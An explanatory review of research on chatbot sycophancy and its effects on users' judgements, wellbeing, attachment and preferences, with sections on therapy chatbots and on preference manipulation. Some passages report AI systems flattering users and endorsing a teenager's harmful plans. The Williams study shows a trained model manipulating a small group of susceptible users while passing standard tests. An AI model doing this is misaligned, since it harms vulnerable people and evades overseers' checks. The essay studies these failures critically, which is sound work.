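
| Prompts | Number | People who approved | Models that approved, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
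| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal actions | 6,560 | no figure | 47% |

The best-known result, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", is easy to misread as a relative increase. On the advice questions, humans affirmed users 39% of the time, and the chart shows an average difference of 48 for the models. That difference is almost certainly in percentage points, and adding it to 39% gives the 87% in the table. A relative increase of 49% would put the models at only 58%.

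The figures also cover fewer replies than the dataset sizes suggest. The 87% counts only replies that took a clear position, which for a typical model were 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice questions. The zero in the second row follows from how Cheng and colleagues selected the posts, so the gap in that row does not estimate how chatbots and people differ in general.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how approval affects people. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes in which the community had condemned the poster but GPT-4o had not. Each read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the average answer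 after an approving reply differed from the average after a disapproving one.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the imagined disputes, 75% of participants who had read the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in their message to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving reply.

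Participants nonetheless rated the quality of the approving replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the approving chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". A company that A/B tested the two chatbots and looked only at ratings and return visits would release the approving one.

Whether an endorsement was warm or flat and machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less, but the AI label made no significant difference to either outcome.

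No group in the experiments read a neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves rather than from approval making them surer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* uses a neutral chatbot as the comparison and adds a challenging one in two of its studies, which should separate these effects.

No one established who was right in the real conflicts, either. In a preprint with the same title, which covers only two of the experiments and 1,604 participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some participants must have been treated badly, and their extra conviction may have been accurate. The woman with the bullying sister would count in these results as less willing to repair a relationship, though she may be safer not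 repairing it.

Reddit's verdicts are a better standard for the imagined disputes, and Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline for the models. But Reddit users and crowdworkers may share American assumptions about what people owe their relatives. The live experiment measured participants' intentions immediately after a single conversation. The researchers did not check whether participants later rang the person they had quarrelled with, or study the effects of months of such conversations.

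### Ten bots and three teenagers

Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, looked at younger and far more vulnerable users. Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, played three troubled teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, companion bots and apps sold as therapy. Each teenager asked the bot to support two bad ideas.

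Nine of the ten bots endorsed a depressed 15-year-old girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month and speak only to her AI friends. Some called it "mature" or "bold", and some offered to draft a letter persuading her parents. Three also endorsed her wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", which Clark intended as a euphemism for suicide, though it isn't clear that the bots recognized it as one. Four supported a boy with mania who wanted to leave school and start a street mission, and three supported a 14-year-old boy who was thinking of dating his 24-year-old teacher. Only one supported the same boy's plan to bring a knife to school, and none supported cocaine use.

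Clark reports 19 endorsements out of 60 (32%), although the article's tables add up to 20. The bots firmly opposed drugs and, with one exception, weapons, which are obvious dangers. They were worst at recognising danger when a depressed girl described it as looking after herself. One bot raised concerns about an idea but gave way when pressed, treating support for the person as agreement with the plan: "I'm here to listen and support you no matter what."

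The test was small and demanding. One researcher chose the bots, wrote the cases, praised the bots for being supportive, pressed each for a clear answer and scored the results. The test also can't separate sycophancy from ignorance. A bot that failed to recognize a problem with a month of isolation might have given a worried aunt the same answer. Asking it the question once as the girl and once as the aunt would have shown which of the two explained its answer.

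### Newer models and the cost of a fix

Sycophancy persists in models newer than those in these experiments. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families, at different stages of training. They distinguish two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. One is *capitulation*, in which a model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects. It was largely absent from models that had only been through pretraining, and present in every version after that. Since these later versions included models at the imitation stage, imitation may be enough to produce capitulation before any preference optimisation.

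When the user objected and named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up answers they had held firmly as often as answers they had held loosely. A sensible adviser would give way more easily when unsure. Yao and colleagues tested open models on questions with correct answers, so their result doesn't show how often the commercial chatbots of late 2026 give way, or how often chatbots do so when giving advice about a sister.

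Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user who is wrong. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is β · ln(M₁/M₀), or zero if M₁ is no larger than M₀. In the example where 60% of raters prefer A and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.405, which equals A's lead in reward. The trained chatbot then writes A half the time, as the starting model did. The penalty does not remove any sycophancy the starting model already had.

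The calculation is theoretical, although Shapira and colleagues point to a 2024 experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which a penalty for agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Such a penalty requires knowing that the user is wrong and having a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when agreement can be as slight as a choice of words.

A developer could penalise all approval of the user's side in a quarrel, whether or not the user deserved it. With a penalty of 0.8, the chatbot in the example would send A, the flattering reply, only 2% of the time. But it would also ask a woman whose sister had bullied her for years to consider how her sister would tell the story. A test that counted only unwarranted agreement would score this as a success. To catch this failure, developers also need to test cases in which the user is right and count how often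 the chatbot argues anyway.

The evidence is mixed on whether reducing sycophancy also means giving up warmth. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) cites a paper titled *Training Language Models to Be Warm Can Reduce Accuracy and Increase Sycophancy*. Yet with a single instruction, Chi and colleagues got therapist-style replies from GPT-5.6 that were more soothing than its default ones and endorsed less. Such replies may be harder to train for than to write, since lay raters did not find them more helpful than the friend's.

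## Whether satisfying conversations leave people better off

Cheng and colleagues found that people rated an approving chatbot highly immediately after a single conversation. To learn whether such conversations help people, researchers have to measure how people feel about a chatbot and then follow up with the same people weeks later. Three teams did this in trials published in late 2025 and 2026, and none found that the more pleasant conversations had left people measurably better off at follow-up. The best evidence of a benefit comes from chatbots built to treat depression and anxiety.

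### Liking a chatbot and wanting more of it

The woman might find a warm chatbot delightful in the first week and a little boring by the fourth, yet mind having to stop more than she did at first. Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but they can separate in addiction, when someone pursues a drug or a bet that gives less and less pleasure.

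Kirk and colleagues tested whether chatbots can produce a mild form of this split. They varied how much a chatbot acted like a friend to its user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing personal interest. They did this with a *steering vector* rather than an instruction to be friendly, because users can persuade a chatbot to drop such an instruction. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's at one stage of the processing. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of replies, one that invited a relationship and one that avoided it, so that adding the vector made inviting replies more likely.

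The researchers control the vector's strength by multiplying it by a number, λ (lambda). At λ = 1 they add the whole vector, and at λ = 0.5 they add half of it. At λ = −1 they subtract it, which makes the model cold and formal. In the trial, they randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with λ ranging from −1 to 1. Of the 2,028 UK adults who enrolled, 1,996 had at least one conversation. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half of them discussed personal and emotional topics, and half discussed UK policy.

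In the first session, participants rated the friendly versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0) on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points because ratings of the friendly versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. A company that compared the two after one conversation would have overestimated the friendly versions' lasting lead in engagement almost threefold. Over the month, participants found both kinds about equally helpful on average.

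Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Users of the friendly versions scored 6 points higher on this measure of *separation distress*. Distress rose by about 2 points a week across all participants, and faster among users of the friendly versions. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

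Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be ordinary sadness at an ending. As a behavioural measure, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people in a related trial who had talked to the chatbot only once. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials, and on average participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the friendly versions than to the cold ones.

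Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their liking and wanting changed over the month. Both rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more but liked it less. The researchers say this last pattern shows signals of dependency formation, which sounds more clinical than what they measured. The measurement shows only that these people grew sadder on Fridays and gave the conversations lower ratings. The pattern also occurred among users of the cold versions, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the 23%. For every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the friendly chatbot also discussed emotional topics, the figure was one in 11.

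Participants liked the moderately friendly version (λ = 0.5) best and grew most attached to it, while the friendliest version put some of them off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their chatbot at λ = 0.28, already close to the level participants liked best. The vector also raised the model's sycophancy score, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5 in tests outside the trial, so participants may have been responding partly to the model's agreement with them.

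Agreement may keep its appeal for longer than friendliness does. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version felt better understood than users of the neutral one from the start, and the gap grew, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions. The two trials used different models, topics and questions, so it remains unclear whether people on their own tire of flattery.

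### Wellbeing after a few weeks

Growing attachment would be less worrying if people also became better off, as they often do in friendships. Kirk and colleagues had participants complete questionnaires on wellbeing, depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

Users of the friendly and cold versions ended the month with the same average emotional health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary from person to person. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 20 points, that interval runs from one point worse to one point better. The trial rules out all but a tiny average effect over four weeks. Social health did not differ significantly either.

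Users of the friendly versions felt about 2.5 points more positive after a conversation than users of the cold versions did, although this advantage shrank over the month.

People initially liked the emotional conversations more than the political ones, but those who had them ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than the political group, by 0.06 standard deviations. To see whether the emotional conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotional group ended level with them, and the political group ended slightly better off. Talking about personal troubles may therefore have had no effect, while arguing about policy helped slightly. This comparison is only suggestive because, again, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

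Talking about a problem might help more if it leads to action. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,302 UK adults, who each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the chatbot's instructions differed between groups. A ninth group talked about hobbies and interests.

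Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group, where the chatbot also made suggestions, 60% said the same. People were not much more cautious when the stakes were higher. They reported following more than 60% of the high-stakes recommendations, as judged by an AI model that rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each one was. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have exaggerated to please the researchers, but one short conversation still seems to have influenced what many of them did.

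The advice did not make participants measurably happier. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a wellbeing score combined from ten measures. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The temporary reduction in wellbeing reported in the paper's abstract is relative to the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues attribute the early gap to a brief lift from talking about hobbies, after which wellbeing returned to roughly where it had started.

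The woman would probably feel worse after talking about her sister for 20 minutes than after talking about her garden for the same time. As with exposure therapy, that discomfort could be worthwhile if it led to something better, so the early gap is not an argument against giving advice. However, no later gain appeared in this trial.

People who followed the advice did report greater improvements in wellbeing than people who ignored it. The same was true in the hobby group, where the association was, if anything, stronger. The difference is therefore not proof that the advice works, though a company could easily present it that way. One plausible explanation is that people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better.

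The trial had no group that went without a conversation, so it can't show whether the advice was better than no advice. The chatbot also had an unusual safeguard, a second model that checked every reply and had the chatbot rewrite any that looked harmful. Without this check, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

### Relationships outside the chat

The woman's wellbeing score could stay the same while her relationships got worse. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for such changes, and chose topics where flattery could do harm. Participants discussed things they had done or were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep.

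Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Because this compares two chatbots, it does not by itself show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered this measure as exploratory rather than as one of the trial's main outcomes.

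Only one of the four main outcomes differed significantly between users of the sycophantic chatbot and users of the neutral one. People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them, how willing they were to accept that they might be wrong, or how favourably they compared themselves with others. They also spent about the same amount of time with other people, and their general mood did not differ.

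Users of the sycophantic chatbot saw their friends as often as before but were less satisfied. The researchers suggest that the chatbot changed their standard of comparison. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the chatbot, while the gap for users of the sycophantic chatbot was only 0.13 points. In a statistical model, the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The researchers did not randomly assign the gap, so something else may have caused both the narrower gap and the lower satisfaction.

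A separate experiment with 592 people gives the explanation some support. Participants who had just discussed a problem with the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand it (d = 0.18). They were also more inclined to feel they had talked about it enough (d = 0.26). After an hour of easy sympathy from a chatbot, the woman might find her husband's questions tiring and not raise the subject with him.

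Ibrahim and colleagues tested a further 1,099 people and found no evidence for another possible explanation, that flattery turns people against those they have quarrelled with. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no less able to see that person's perspective.

This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' results, but their experiments had no neutral chatbot and measured how right people felt rather than how much they blamed the other person. The woman could become surer that she was right to stop answering her sister's calls without thinking worse of her sister.

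In the last of the five studies, which together had 3,075 participants, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

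Yet when the researchers asked 228 other people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem, emotional support and validation mattered far more to them from someone close to them than from an AI. Stated and revealed preferences again differ. The choice also came after only three exchanges with each chatbot, and the four-week trial suggests that people can like a chatbot less later than they did at first.

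### Ratings at the time and after regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Unlike in a trial, the researchers did not decide how long people talked or what about. AI models classified the conversations, so the researchers did not have to read them.

They were looking for *disempowerment*, which they define as a conversation leading someone to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone went on to believe or do, so the researchers mainly counted conversations with the potential to disempower, such as one where a chatbot calls a user's partner "toxic" and says what the user must do about it. If Claude judged the sister in this way and the woman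 accepted the judgement without question, the conversation would probably qualify.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (roughly 8%) than in those about software development (below 1%).

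To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. They did so less often than average when the text suggested that the user had actually made a judgement or taken an action against their own values. In the December conversations, for instance, some users sent relatives or former partners a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

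The classifier identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret, and people who write that they regret something seldom press thumbs up. The result therefore doesn't prove that people see through such conversations once they have acted on them. Ratings from users who had apparently adopted false beliefs are more revealing, and these remained above average. If Claude helped convince the woman that her sister was plotting against her, she might end the relationship and remain grateful for the warning.

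Users who press the rating buttons may also be atypical, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The classifier's severity ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of cases, but with only four levels, confusing a moderate case with a severe one counts as a success.

Users' apparent preference for disempowering replies does not automatically carry over to a reward model. Sharma and colleagues created 360 prompts that invited such replies, drafted 32 replies to each, and selected the best using a reward model they had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting from larger sets of drafts did not substantially raise or lower the share of disempowering replies, so the reward model neither reproduced the users' apparent preference nor corrected for it.

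### Chatbots built for treatment

People can like a chatbot and also improve after using it. Researchers at Dartmouth College spent years developing Therabot, a chatbot for people with mental illness, in consultation with psychologists and psychiatrists. They wrote its original training set to reflect established psychotherapy practice, especially cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

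*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults who had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the 106 people who used the chatbot, Therabot, said they could trust it about as much as a mental health professional. Their depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%.

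These percentages compare users with their own condition at the start of the trial, so they overstate the chatbot's effect. People often volunteer for a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would have improved anyway. If symptoms in the comparison group had fallen by 20%, for example, only 31 of the 51 percentage points would be due to Therabot. The comparison with people who did not have the chatbot is therefore more important than the 51%. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that Therabot users improved more than those people did.

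However, the Therabot study compared users with people on a waiting list. The users received therapeutic techniques, but they also got regular attention, something to talk to and a reason to expect improvement. Comparing them with a waiting list can't separate the effects of these, and being on the list may even discourage people from seeking help elsewhere. Luettgau and colleagues used a stricter comparison, a group that chatted about hobbies. Without that group, they might have credited the advice with a benefit that people got just as readily from talking about hobbies.

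Later trials have used more demanding comparisons. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, or questionnaires alone. If a therapy chatbot helps people more than questionnaires alone but no more than ChatGPT, its therapeutic method has probably added little. But with about 62 people in each group, a trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and would usually miss one as small as those in the general-population trials.

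*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a trial that compared two versions of the CBT chatbot Woebot, one with generative AI and one that followed fixed rules. This comparison isolates what generative AI adds, but the trial lasted only two weeks. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, studied engagement as a means to treatment. Getting people to practise CBT more may help them in a way that an extra hour discussing the sister's motives would not. Several of the researchers work for Limbic, a company that develops such tools.

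Older chatbots have been studied for longer. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found consistent short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety. In the earliest of the randomised trials, students who used Woebot for two weeks ended up about 0.44 standard deviations less depressed than students who received only information, but the two groups did not differ in anxiety.

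These results are compatible with the null results in the general population. Someone who scores 16 on the PHQ-9 has more room to improve than someone who scores 3, who can improve by at most 3 points. Treatment chatbots also apply established methods to a defined problem, whereas Heinz and colleagues point out that companion chatbots can be highly engaging without having been trained or tested for clinical symptoms. The Therabot trial shows that people can like a chatbot that helps them, but not that training a chatbot to be liked would make it similarly helpful.

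### Small averages and people in crisis

In all three general-population trials, how people felt about a conversation when it ended was a poor guide to their wellbeing weeks later. But the trials are not fully independent, because two of the papers share four authors and all three teams recruited paid volunteers through the website Prolific. The trials also used GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, which are old models by late 2026.

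The effects they did find are small. A randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied with their social life than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the choice of chatbot made no difference. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. This is true if the effects last, but the trials ended after three or four weeks, and the difference could grow, level off or disappear over a year.

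A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that sycophancy had stronger effects on people with weaker social ties or greater trust in AI. Luettgau and colleagues found that about 6% to 8% of participants worsened enough to cross a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety. The rates were similar whether people had discussed problems or hobbies, so the advice was probably not the cause.

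Neither check could detect rare but serious harm. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 1,000, lowering that person's emotional health by two standard deviations. The average would fall by 0.002 standard deviations, far too little to detect in a trial with a margin of error of 0.05. Even if 2,000 people used the chatbot and none came to serious harm, the trial could rule out only rates above about 1 in 670. It could not rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 100,000 people harmed among 100 million users.

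People in crisis also use chatbots differently from paid volunteers, who talk for 5 to 20 minutes about topics chosen by researchers. Luettgau and colleagues avoided intensive or crisis use for ethical and safety reasons. Nobody could ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot designed to agree with them. The Therabot trial came closer to studying people in crisis by enrolling people with diagnosed disorders, but its first author, Michael Heinz, warned in Dartmouth's announcement that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the researchers' caution that such systems can endanger people in a crisis without clinicians' oversight.

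In about 1 in 300 of the Claude conversations, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had the potential to disempower them. But Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether the conversations made users' problems worse or whether people with worse problems asked more of the chatbot.

Benefits in a crisis are just as hard to detect. If a conversation got a suicidal person safely through one night, an average wellbeing score among healthy volunteers a month later would not show it.

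## When the chatbot changes what the user wants

Suppose the woman starts out wanting frank advice about her sister. After ten weeks of nightly conversations, she wants reassurance, and only from the chatbot. A developer who set out to satisfy her preferences must now choose between two sets that favour different replies. People also adapt their preferences to hardship without a chatbot, but here the chatbot can change the preferences that are used to score it in training.

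### Preferences that move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a system repeatedly takes an action, receives a reward and ends up in a new state. Normally, one fixed function determines the reward. In their version, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, the reward is

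R_θ(s, a, s′)

where s is the state before the action, a is the action and s′ is the state after it. θ (theta) stands for everything about the person that affects how they judge the action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the state, so the same reply might earn a 5 from the woman in March and an 8 in May.

If one policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best according to every θ the person might come to have, the developer can adopt it. Otherwise, the developer must decide which θ counts. In one example, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but once converted he rates each further one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them has a positive total from the third exposure onward, even though Bob initially wanted none of this.

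The woman's case can work the same way. Suppose honest replies earn 6 points of approval from her each week, or 60 over ten weeks. Replies that foster reliance, perhaps by hinting that nobody else would understand, earn only 5 points a week for the first two weeks. She then comes to depend on them and gives them 8 points a week for the remaining eight weeks, for a total of 74. The two totals are equal at 18 after three weeks, and the replies that foster reliance stay ahead after that. A developer who counted only the first two weeks of approval would therefore choose honest replies, but counting all ten would favor the replies that foster reliance.

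Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way switch between them. If the average approval available after the switch is higher than the best available without it, a system that maximises approval as it comes in will cause the switch, provided the time horizon is long enough. Here the average is 8 after the switch and 6 without it.

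### Eight objectives

The obvious remedy is to score replies by different preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this. To apply them here, suppose the woman would rate a week without the chatbot 5.5 both before and after she becomes reliant. Suppose also that, once reliant, she would rate honest replies only 2 because she finds them hurtful, and that only the reliance-fostering replies change her preferences.

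| Objective | Preferences that score the replies | Policy chosen over ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Hers in each week, as it passes | Reliance, 74 to 60 |
| Final | Hers at the end, applied to all ten weeks | Reliance, 80 to 60 |
| Initial | Hers at the start, applied to all ten weeks | Honesty, 60 to 50 |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the chatbot | Honesty, 60 to 50 |
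| Current, without influence | Hers in each week, but the chatbot must leave them as they would have been without it | Honesty, 60 |
| Myopic | Hers now, for this week only | Honesty, 6 to 5 |
| Privileged | One set that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every set she might have; none may rate the policy below having no chatbot | No chatbot |

Training on the user's current preferences and training on her final preferences both reward the chatbot for making her reliant on it. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the final-preference objective because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

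Using her initial preferences protects her in this example only because she started out wanting honesty. If she had arrived already reliant on another chatbot, the same objective would favour keeping her reliant by 80 to 20. The objective can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would urge him to become a poet and to remain one.

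The natural-shifts objective allows only changes in preferences that would have happened anyway. If the woman would have grown more bitter by herself, her growing bitterness becomes the standard for judging replies. A rule against any influence is stricter. Reply B might make her want a reconciliation she had not wanted before, in which case the rule would forbid it. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only policy this rule permits.

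A myopic system, which considers only immediate reward, cannot plan to make the user reliant on it, but it will still influence the user if doing so raises that reward. Clickbait is the paper's example, since it wins a click today and loses trust later. A longer horizon can remove some kinds of influence while making others worthwhile for the system. Giving one set of preferences priority works if the developer chooses the set well, but someone has to defend that choice.

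The last objective is meant to avoid favoring any one version of the person. Influence is acceptable if every version would rate the result at least as highly as having no chatbot. Among the policies that meet this condition, the goal is to find one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. In the table, the reliant woman would rather have no chatbot than an honest one, and the original woman would rather have none than one that fosters reliance, so neither policy passes, nor does any mixture of the two. Any future self who objects strongly enough can rule out a useful chatbot in this way.

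Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no neat solution, even with complete knowledge of how a person's preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which of a person's changing preferences to serve. The definitions also require knowing what the woman would have wanted if the chatbot had done nothing. Any answer is a guess, because she might have spent those evenings brooding or talking to her husband.

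### Training on simulated approval

In the model, influencing the user is rewarded, but training might not find that strategy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether it would, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the cycle several times.

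In one simulated setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. The researchers call this setting unrealistic because it assumed that every user would react the same way.

In one experiment that resembled therapy, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage these users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice, and it could still identify them when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. Such behaviour is easy to miss, because a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user, and the trained model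 scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The remedies helped only in part. Mixing in conventional safety data had little effect, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Having a second model discard harmful conversations before training often worked better. But in a setting where the chatbot's booking tool failed, this filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that it had made the booking, and the chatbot learned to talk users out of wanting to book instead.

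These results come from models that are now long out of date, and no real person gave any feedback. Williams and colleagues also optimised over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, which they attributed to unstable training. Their experiments therefore support the worry about susceptible users but not the prediction about long horizons. Later evidence is mixed. GPT-4o became more sycophantic after an update that drew on real users' thumbs ratings, though perhaps partly for other reasons. In the Claude study, selecting replies with a reward model did not make disempowering ones more common. Much may depend on whether the ratings come from the people using the chatbot.

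### Five days of advice

Real users' preferences seem to change even when nobody has trained the chatbot to change them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that knew nothing about them, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

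Most of the changes happened in all three groups, whether or not the chatbot was personalised. Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, found it more competent and useful, and grew more inclined to take its advice. By the end, they also thought it more acceptable for people to seek friendship from chatbots (up 0.47 points on average) and to tell them intimate things (up 0.74). Acceptance of asking chatbots for advice rose less, by 0.17 points, and the two personalised groups ended up endorsing this use slightly less than the group without personalisation.

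Akbulut and colleagues also report that people became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, except in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire. They suggest that a chatbot working from a file of facts seems more like a machine, so it replaces a human adviser less easily. That explanation is untested. If the woman changed in the same way, she would be less likely to ask for advice from anyone who knew both her and her sister, even though she had not formed a new opinion of her sister.

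Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the changes over the week can't be compared with changes in people who didn't use one. Five days of answering questions about advice and relationships might have shifted some answers even without a chatbot. The trial also doesn't show that the changes were bad for anyone or that they lasted. But it suggests that a developer could cause such shifts unintentionally, and that removing personalisation would not prevent them.

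### Feedback loops and delusions

Much larger changes appear in the records of people who developed delusions while using chatbots. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this can happen because people tend to favour information that fits what they already believe, and chatbots tend to agree and to adapt to what users have written. In this account, a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot treats it as reasonable, and the user returns with a firmer version, which becomes part of the text the chatbot responds to. The researchers expect the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated or who form confident beliefs on little evidence, as some people with psychosis do.

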